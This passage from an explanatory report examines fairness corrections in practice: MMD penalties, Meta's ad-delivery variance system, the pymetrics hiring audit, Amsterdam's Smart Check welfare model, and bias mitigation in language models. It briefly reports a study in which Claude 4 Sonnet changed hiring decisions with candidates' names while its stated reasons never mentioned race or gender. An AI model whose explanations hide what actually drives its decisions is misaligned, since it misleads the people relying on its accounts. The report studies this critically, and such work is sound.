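Correlation has the same weakness as covariance, since two groups can have equal average scores and still receive different decisions. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced it with a penalty on the difference between the groups' whole score distributions. They call their framework MinDiff. Its new penalty uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

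MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are scores from one group, and b and b′ are scores from the other. The function k measures how similar two scores are, and it falls from 1 for identical scores towards 0 as they move apart. In the Gaussian version, k(p, q) = exp(−(p − q)²/l²), and Prost and colleagues set l to 0.1.

Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 0.5, while half of group B has 0.2 and half has 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so the correlation between group and score is zero. But a system that flags scores above 0.7 would flag nobody in A and half of B. The average similarity is 1 within A, 0.5 within B and almost 0 between the groups, so the MMD is about 1.5. If the groups had identical score distributions, these terms would cancel and the MMD would be zero.

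On the Adult dataset, strengthening the correlation penalty reduced the gap in false positive rates from 14 points to 2, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate and leave no gap. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to less than 1 point with accuracy above 83%.

Prost and colleagues then tried both penalties on a production classifier. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, which is still a large disparity. Neither penalty affected performance on the main task. The paper doesn't give the ratio without a penalty or describe a live test of this classifier.

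In a production recommender, the correlation penalty had reduced the total gap in pairwise accuracy by 60%. MMD removed 65% of the remaining gap, leaving about 14% of the original. Online experiments again found no clear effect on overall performance.

### Meta corrects delivery instead of training

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) reduces disparities in who sees housing ads. It followed a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over allegations of discriminatory advertising. The system measures who has seen an ad and adjusts delivery while the ad is running. It is not a fairness constraint in the sense used here, because it doesn't limit a disparity while a model learns.

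The target is the *eligible audience*, the recently active users who match the advertiser's criteria. Meta compares each group's share of the ad's views with its share of all ad views that these users received in the past 30 days. The *variance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each received 50% of all ad views, but men received 40% of the ad's views and women 60%, the variance is (10 + 10)/2 = 10%.

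The settlement sets the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance:

| Views the ad received | Gender variance up to 5% | Gender variance up to 10% | Variance by estimated race up to 5% | Variance by estimated race up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |
| At least 1,000 | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how VRS tries to meet these targets. Ads compete in an auction for each chance to appear, and Meta scores each ad as

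bid × estimated chance of a click or other action + ad quality

VRS multiplies the bid. Suppose an ad bids 2, the chance of a click is 1% and the quality score is 0.01, so its total is 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. It loses to a rival ad with a total of 0.035. If VRS finds that the ad has reached too few men, it can raise the bid by 30% when showing the ad to the current viewer is likely to reduce the imbalance. The total then becomes 2.6 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.036, and the ad wins.

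This resembles the multipliers in Lagrangian training, which also rise while a measured gap exceeds its cap. VRS responds to actual delivery, so it can react when the audience changes, whereas a trained model's weights stay fixed until someone retrains it.

#### What the settlement measures

An outside reviewer checks Meta's compliance every four months. The reviewer, Guidehouse at the time of the study, recalculates the variances from totals that Meta supplies, but does not run test ads or receive information about costs. A passing report is therefore stronger evidence that Meta calculated the variances correctly than that the underlying data are accurate.

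The measure also counts views instead of people. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as perfectly balanced.

Large and small ads also count equally towards the targets. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion views and found that exempting the largest 19% of the ads, as the 81% target for race would allow, would exempt 79% of the views. The terms permit this, but the study does not show that Meta does it.

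#### A test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. They activated it by labelling an ad as a housing ad, although the ads were for things such as hair products, university courses and golf. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a $20 budget.

Variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without VRS, so there was little to correct.

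These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the system works. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's target audience shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads with VRS. Those ads will tend to be close to their own average even if that average differs from Meta's real target. The test is therefore weaker evidence that VRS met Meta's targets than that it changed delivery and made it more consistent.

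Ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. For the hair product ad, four of six comparisons showed levelling down, with fewer people reached in both groups. Imana and colleagues also tested splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. The losses therefore came from Meta's design and were not an unavoidable result of balancing who sees an ad.

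Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, where the effect was much smaller. The hair product ad's audience was 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit, and 60–65% without VRS. This comparison used one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the legal targets mattered. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight of the housing settlement would run until June 2026, so the weaker voluntary version may be a better guide to what happens without oversight.

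### A hiring vendor's test and its results in use

The largest study of hiring algorithms in use examined pymetrics, a vendor that applied a correction for bias. Job applicants play short online games, and a model compares their play with that of successful employees in the same role. pymetrics (2023) states that it "proactively" debiases each algorithm to comply with EEOC rules.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined what this meant in the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid for the audit and gave them access to its code. Its process had four main steps:

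1. Train a support vector machine on 50 to 100 successful employees and a comparison sample from the company's database.
2. Test it on a separate set of typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and gender.
3. Search for a combination of game features that predicts well and passes the four-fifths rule.
4. Release the best model that passes, or no model if none does.

The training data contained no group labels, and pymetrics used race and gender only to test candidate models and choose between them. Its correction was therefore a form of model selection rather than a fairness constraint like Zafar and colleagues'. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code applied the test correctly, and they could not get a biased model past it by manipulating the data. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the fuller report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, also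 quotes a rule from the company's documents that the data scientist picks the model with the least estimated bias among equally valid ones.

The audit did not cover pymetrics' checks on models after release. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence by analysing 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. With all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

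Combining results across positions can hide disparities within them. Suppose a vendor's models recommend 50% of white applicants for both finance and warehouse jobs, but 30% of Black applicants for finance jobs and 70% for warehouse jobs. If equal numbers of Black applicants apply for each job, both groups have an overall rate of 50%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, uses a similar example.

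Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if its ratio was below 80% and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
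| Extra recommendations at the most favoured group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures cover only applicants who had reported their race, about 40% of the total, and exclude positions with fewer than 30 such applicants. The researchers expect the true amount of adverse impact to be higher.

#### Why models that passed could fail

Random variation in the original test sample probably explains little of the adverse impact. If the test set had 2,000 people from each of five racial groups, the difference between two groups' pass rates would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

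A more likely cause is that the test set differed from the real applicants. pymetrics assembled the test set from people who had applied for other jobs, and Wilson and colleagues could not verify that it represented each new applicant pool. A model can also pass by a very small margin. One that accepts 50% of one group and 41% of another in the test passes with a ratio of 82%, but if the second rate falls to 39% among actual applicants, the ratio drops to 78% and the model fails. A stricter target before release, such as 90%, would have left more room for such changes.

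Some employers also asked for changes to the standard process, and the audit's conclusions don't cover models built with those changes. pymetrics told the auditors that it rechecks released models and replaces those that fail, so some of the failures may have come from models it later withdrew.

The 2026 study shows that a check before release did not reliably keep disparities within the limit once the models were in use. The check may still have helped, since nobody knows what the same models would have done without it. Bommasani and colleagues also couldn't see whom the employers hired, or whether an equally useful model with less adverse impact was available.

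Even if every model had passed, the test would not have limited how often one person could be rejected across many applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. An applicant's stored game results were reused in applications for up to 330 days.

### Audits where the correction is unknown

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined an algorithm that assigned risk scores to Dutch students from 2012 to 2023. The audit covered more than 250,000 students and used a tool that looks for disparities without data on protected groups. The tool detected known differences between students with a non-European migration background and other students. The abstract mentions no earlier attempt to correct the algorithm, so this disparity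 is not evidence that a fairness constraint failed.

Sometimes even the organization that uses a system can't find out how it works. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) is an audit of Barcelona's public employment service, which uses software from an outside vendor to find and shortlist candidates. The auditors had five years of decision data and could examine the whole recruitment process, including the human steps. But the vendor gave the service only limited access to its matching logic and evaluation results. With such limited access, a public agency can measure a disparity and still be unable to tell whether the software, a correction inside it or a recruiter caused it.

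Audits that employers publish are also a poor guide to typical systems. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but employers have considerable discretion over whether the law applies to them. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 finding that only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit report, and that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. Employers with bad results have an obvious reason not to publish them. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance also appears to let a vendor combine data from several employers, which would hide position-level disparities like those at pymetrics.

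Amsterdam's welfare agency, which published results from both development and a pilot, is a rare exception.

### Missing group data

Vendors made claims about fairness before outsiders could check them. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) reviewed what hiring vendors disclosed and noted that little was known about how vendors used these methods in practice. One reason is that many organizations don't know which groups people belong to. Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 machine learning practitioners and surveyed 267, and found that some product teams had only coarse information, such as the demographics of a neighbourhood or school.

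The companies in this section each found a partial solution. Google relied on the few users who shared their demographics. pymetrics used a voluntary survey and told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed it. But in the data that Bommasani and colleagues received, only 40% of applicants had reported a race. Employers could prevent pymetrics from collecting this information, which may explain part of the difference.

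Missing data also helps explain why pymetrics did not use a fairness constraint in training. Wilson and colleagues note that such methods need group labels for the training data, and that employers may not want to disclose their employees' demographics. The labels would have been of limited use anyway, because some groups can be very small. If 10% of 50 successful employees are Black, the constraint would rely on data from only five Black employees.

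Meta estimates race from a person's surname and postcode. Errors in such estimates usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a system approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and 20% of the people in each estimated group belong to the other group. The measured rates are 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% and 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%, so the gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20. If a developer reduced the measured gap to 3 points, the true gap would still be 5.

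This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the decisions. If the system treats people with distinctive surnames differently from others in their group, the estimate could be too high or too low.

### Legal limits on collecting and using group data

For most consumer loans other than mortgages, US federal credit rules generally prohibit lenders from asking applicants about race or sex. A lender that wants to train with a fairness constraint therefore usually has to estimate group membership, with the errors just described.

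European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and some other traits, but Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Bommasani and colleagues think hiring systems like pymetrics' likely count as high-risk. The exception removes one legal obstacle for developers of these systems, but it doesn't require applicants to reveal their ethnicity.

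A company that has the data may still face legal limits on how it uses it. Raghavan and colleagues find that debiasing techniques create difficulties under US discrimination law. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of race and gender, but US regulators don't recognize those combinations in their hiring guidelines. Choosing a less accurate model to equalize results for such groups could have exposed the company or its clients to a legal dispute, so the parties left these groups out of the audit.

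The vendor pymetrics gave independent researchers its data under an agreement that did not let it edit or block the study, and the researchers publicly reported adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues worry that this will discourage other vendors from sharing data, or even from collecting demographic information. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

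## Amsterdam's welfare model, from test to pilot

Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias before and after correcting it, and again on live applications. Few public agencies have done this. *Applied and Filtered* notes that there is a lot of research on AI in employment and welfare services but few independent evaluations of systems in use. The correction was reweighting, not a fairness constraint, so the case is only indirect evidence about constraints.

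Much of what outsiders know comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that requested the city's code and documents in January 2023. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

### Smart Check and its training records

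When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found a problem, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

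Smart Check is an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. Its 15 features include previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The city's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that leaving out such features often fails to remove a disparity.

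The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

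The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The training data covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, so the two figures measure different things, but ordinary applications almost certainly contain a much smaller share of problem cases. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model may have learned caseworkers' biases.

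### The city's criterion

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose to equalize the *false positive share* (second row). The model would wrongly flag 137 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, a share 1.29 times as high. City officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that each group should carry the same burden. They rejected the measure in the last row because they thought it focused on the model's efficiency. The model looks worse for Dutch applicants by that measure, which is an example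 of how fairness criteria conflict when base rates differ.

The false positive share combines two quantities:

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

Here p is the proportion of a group labelled investigation-worthy. The figures in the table imply that p was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The shares are 0.53 × 25.86% = 13.7% and 0.40 × 43.88% = 17.7%, after rounding. An 18-point gap in false positive rates becomes a 4-point gap on the city's measure because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants were labelled not investigation-worthy, and only applicants with that label could count as wrongly flagged. If investigators had labelled non-Dutch applicants too harshly, some wrongful flags would have counted as correct, and the city's measure would understate the share of that group wrongly flagged.

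### Reweighting the records

The city first tried the model in a "pre-pilot" on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center story, the model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

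To correct the model, the city gave more weight to cases worth investigating when the person had a Western nationality, and less when the person had a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. *AI Fairness 360* (2018) describes a widely used toolkit that includes a standard method of this kind. The method weights each combination of group and label so that both groups have the same weighted rate of positive labels.

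Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the training data are labeled worth investigating. Weights of 1.25 for the 40 and 0.83 for the 60 make each group count as 50. The remaining 60 Western applicants get a weight of 0.83, and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants get 1.25. The weighted data then have no overall association between nationality and the label. Ordinary training on these data can still produce unequal false positive shares because the loss doesn't include them, so the city had to measure the result.

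On the pre-pilot data, the correction nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny. The gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and this disparity grew. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

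These results are somewhat uncertain even as a description of the stored data. When the city reran parts of the analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test records. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they led to the same conclusions.

### The pilot

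The city then used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but started in April according to city sources. The table shows which group was more often wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | women |
| Original model, pre-pilot | non-Dutch, by 30% | men, by 14% |
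| Reweighted model, pre-pilot | about equal | men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | women, by 22% |

In the pilot, both disparities were the reverse of those in the original model. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation barely differed from the caseworkers' rate.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers assessed the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human review alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city had nothing to compare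 it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim of improvement relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

### How much could be chance

The articles about the pilot give no group sizes, but the model scored nearly 1,600 applications in total, which is enough for a rough estimate. Suppose half came from women and half from men. The uncertainty in the 22% difference then depends on how common wrongful flags were:

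| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 0.81 to 1.83 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 1.01 to 1.47 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of men. The comparison by nationality is even less certain if one group was much smaller than the other.

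The earlier measurements were noisy too. The smallest non-Dutch group consistent with all four percentages for the original model has 345 people, 61 of them wrongly flagged. In a group of that size, the 17.68% share alone has a margin of error of 4 points, as large as its distance from the Dutch figure. The gap in false positive rates is too big to dismiss as noise, so the original model probably treated the two groups differently. But after reweighting, there could still have been a moderate gap in either direction, even though the groups appeared equal. The city also judged the correction on the same pre-pilot data it had used to find the problem. If it tried several sets of weights and kept the one that looked fairest, some of the improvement was due to chance.

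### Other explanations for the reversal

The extra investigations probably happened because problem cases made up over half of the training data but only a small share of real applications. If half the training cases were problem cases, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application was worth investigating. If only 7% of real applications were problem cases, and nothing else had changed, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. To keep the chance at 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was too low and that this would have been easy to fix.

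The same change does not explain why Dutch applicants fared worse. Suppose reweighting had equalized the false positive share at 15%, with 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating, as in the earlier figures. The false positive rates would then be about 28% and 37%. If 93% of both groups were instead not worth investigating, the model would wrongly flag 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch applicants. So if only the base rates had changed, non-Dutch applicants should again have fared worse. For Dutch applicants to fare worse, more than about 24% of non-Dutch applicants in the pilot would have had to be worth investigating, which seems implausible.

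A higher threshold might have changed the disparity as well as the number of flags, because the two groups' scores may be distributed differently. If many Dutch applicants had scores just above 0.56 and many non-Dutch applicants had scores above 0.9, raising the threshold would mainly spare Dutch applicants. The individual scores would be needed to determine how a higher threshold would have affected the disparity.

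The applicants may also have changed between the pre-pilot and the summer of 2023. If their assets or housing histories differed, the correction could have backfired, as it did with Schrouff and colleagues' intensive-care model. Nobody has published the comparison of features that would show whether this happened.

Subjective labels are another possible explanation, because an employee had to decide whether each flag was justified and may have judged differently when the decision had consequences. The pilot's disparities also ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own. This may be a coincidence, or staff may have judged some groups' applications by a different standard in both settings, or both screening methods may have flagged applicants for the same features.

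The nationality correction is more likely to explain the disparity for parents than the one for women. The disparity for parents grew as soon as the city reweighted the data. On the pre-pilot data, the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, so reweighting alone did not cause the later disparity against women. Either something else changed before or during the pilot, or one of the measurements was off by chance.

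The poorly set threshold convincingly explains the number of investigations, but none of the explanations for the reversal is convincing. The pilot shows that the city could not rely on the equality it had measured in development. It is much weaker evidence that the model had become biased against Dutch applicants and women.

### What a constraint would have changed

A fairness constraint could have capped the false positive share, or a smooth stand-in for it, during training, which would have been a more direct way to reach the city's target than reweighting. But reweighting had already brought the nationality groups close to equality on the pre-pilot data, so a constraint could have improved little on that result. It would also have shared reweighting's weaknesses, because it would have used labels from the same past investigations and applied its cap to a population in which problem cases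 were heavily overrepresented. The disparities in the pilot could still have differed in size and direction, because a constrained model would have flagged different people.

A constraint can cover several attributes at once, so the city could also have capped disparities between men and women and between parents and people without children. But with only 3,400 training records, each additional group makes the estimates less reliable. The developer also has to think of each group beforehand, and no list of caps can protect every possible subgroup. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a correction for migrants in general might leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

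### Stopping the pilot

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain it would prevent unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

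That request was statistically reasonable. If the true shares were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, a test would need about 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assuming the pilot lasted three months, a year at the same pace would have supplied about that many. But some applicants would have undergone needless investigations while the city collected its data.

The critics mainly questioned whether the city should use such a model, rather than its statistical results. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had called for an end to the project. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response. De Zwart argued that the city hadn't shown the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating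 unequal treatment. A longer pilot could have tested the model's usefulness, but it couldn't have resolved the council's objection to profiling applicants this way at all.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. His criticism of the decision is fair, but it does not show that the model would have done better.

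The city has since planned to measure the caseworkers' bias more directly. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter from Groot Wassink to the council, announced a pilot that would add random checks to investigations prompted by suspicion. The random checks would fill a gap in the records, as lending to a random sample of refused applicants would, but the city would have to investigate some people it had no reason to suspect.

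## Language models in hiring and other decisions

Amsterdam's Smart Check produced a single type of score for one kind of decision. One company may use a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, to screen résumés, while another uses the same model to answer medical questions. To write a fairness constraint, a developer needs favourable decisions to count, each person's group and, for error-based criteria, the true outcomes. A company that trains a general model usually has none of this information.

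### Why a group constraint is hard to write

A page of advice has no approval rate to compare across groups, and the provider rarely knows the group of the user or of the people the advice describes. Customers may build products for the most important uses, such as ranking job applicants, long after training has ended.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that better measurement would not solve these problems. A model meets a group criterion for a particular population, as the earlier examples with a second city showed, and a general model serves many populations at once. Deleting the sensitive attribute doesn't work either, because ordinary text reveals it in many ways. Some medical tasks also need the attribute, so a correction that suits lending could do harm in a clinic.

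Their argument, which they acknowledge is conceptual, concerns fairness across all uses of a model. Fairness is easier to achieve in a single use. If a bank asks a model only whether to approve a loan, the bank can use the probability of the answer "yes" as a score. It can then fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own records, with a fairness penalty on the gap between the groups' average scores. Like Zafar and colleagues' covariance, this gap can be small even when decisions are unequal, and the bank still needs to know which group each applicant belongs to.

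Researchers often avoid that requirement with a *counterfactual* test. They write two prompts that differ only in a name or a word such as "female", and compare the answers. This measures a different disparity, because a model that ignores names can still fail demographic parity, just like one that never receives the sensitive attribute. Most of the gaps reported below come from counterfactual tests.

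### What researchers have tried in training

For a single task with tabular records, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared fine-tuning on the full training data with putting a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning was significantly fairer in 72.2% of comparisons, even without a fairness method, and adjusting the data beforehand helped further. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) instead tries to achieve demographic parity through the prompt, and notes that some classical fairness methods don't carry over directly to language models.

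Another approach balances the training text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes *counterfactual data augmentation*, in which developers add copies of sentences with the words that identify a group swapped, so that "she is an engineer" appears as often as "he is an engineer". Like reweighting, this changes what the model learns from but does not limit its output.

Companies also train models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. If most of these people belong to one group, the model may fit that group's preferences best. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss:

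(1 − χ) × average loss across groups + χ × loss of the worst-off group

If two groups have losses of 0.4 and 0.8 and χ = 0.5, the total is half the average loss plus half the worst-off group's loss, or 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. A higher χ protects the worst-off group more but can worsen the average. The method concerns how well the model serves the groups whose preferences it learned, so it doesn't equalize decisions about job applicants.

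#### A penalty on paired prompts

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a fairness penalty on free-form answers. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a separate *reward model* scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

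The reward model was biased. It scored the same answer higher for a prompt about a white person than for one about a Black person in 69% of comparisons, and higher for a man than for a woman in 74%. A constant bonus for one group wouldn't affect training, which only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers written for the group in the prompt. The language model could therefore raise its score by tailoring answers to race or sex, even for questions where neither mattered.

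The most successful penalty takes the answers written for a man, swaps the gendered words, and scores them as answers to the woman's prompt. It then compares them with the answers written for her:

½ × (average reward of her answers − average reward of his reworded answers)²

If the woman's answers average a score of 8 and the man's reworded answers average 7, the first term is 0.5. A second term makes the same comparison under the man's prompt. In each term, both sets of answers are scored under the same prompt, so any bonus the prompt adds equally to every answer cancels out.

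Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts and trained on the 1,737 pairs in which race or sex should make no difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but also made its answers depend more on race and sex. The penalty reduced this side effect with little loss of helpfulness, as measured by the reward model on other prompts. Three language models used as judges also rated the answers of the model trained with the penalty as the most even-handed, although the judges agreed only modestly.

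None of the methods prevented the side effect entirely. When the training data also included questions where race or sex matters, the gap in a separate test of yes-or-no decisions grew as large with the penalty as without it.

Each training run took about 30 hours on three GPUs, or 90 GPU-hours. Demir and colleagues don't report how much time the penalty adds, which requires scoring every answer twice. They also describe a method by Choi and others (2026) that is closer to a fairness constraint in the strict sense. It trains the reward model under constraints such as demographic parity or equalized odds, and bounds how much less fair the resulting language model can be.

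### Hiring prompts with company details

A model that passes a bias test may still treat groups differently in use, for three reasons. The correction may fail under realistic conditions, in which case the model needs a better one. The test may have measured the wrong thing, in which case a better test is needed. Or the provider may have changed the model since the test, which then needs to be repeated.

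Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provide the clearest evidence of a failed correction, in this case an instruction in the prompt rather than a change in training. They gave models 111 real IT résumés, with names changed to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the results below are averages over all four.

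When Karvonen and Marks gave language models simple prompts, the interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points. They then added a company's name, its locations and text about its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

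Asking these three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone. Under a slightly looser limit, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

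Part of the increase may come from how many decisions were close. The table shows the share of candidates that four open models accepted.

| Model | Simple prompt | With company details | With company details, after internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 33% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 79% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 87% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% | 67% |

A candidate's name can change a close decision much more easily than a clear one, and a model that accepts 95% of candidates probably makes few close decisions. The instructions may therefore never have worked well on borderline candidates, and the simple test may have included too few such candidates to show it.

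The last column shows the effect of a different correction, which edits the finished model as it runs. Karvonen and Marks found the direction in which the model's internal values differ between groups, then moved every input to the midpoint along that direction. If one group averages 3 and the other averages 1, every input is set to 2. This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only sign of race in the résumé was membership of a college alumni network.

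The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate by 13 points. Closing the gaps probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because lifting everyone to the most favoured group's rate would raise the overall rate by only about half of each gap. An employer would have to check that the edited model was still selective enough. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

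### Whether bias scores predict bias in use

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked in *Bias in Language Models* whether a simple test can identify the least biased model for a realistic task. They measured how strongly three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Flan-PaLM, both now old, linked 40 occupations to men or women. They did not try to correct the models.

The simple tests used single sentences, such as one that begins "accountant is" and has the model supply the next word. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. For each task, each Llama-2 model wrote 30 texts per occupation, or 1,200 in total.

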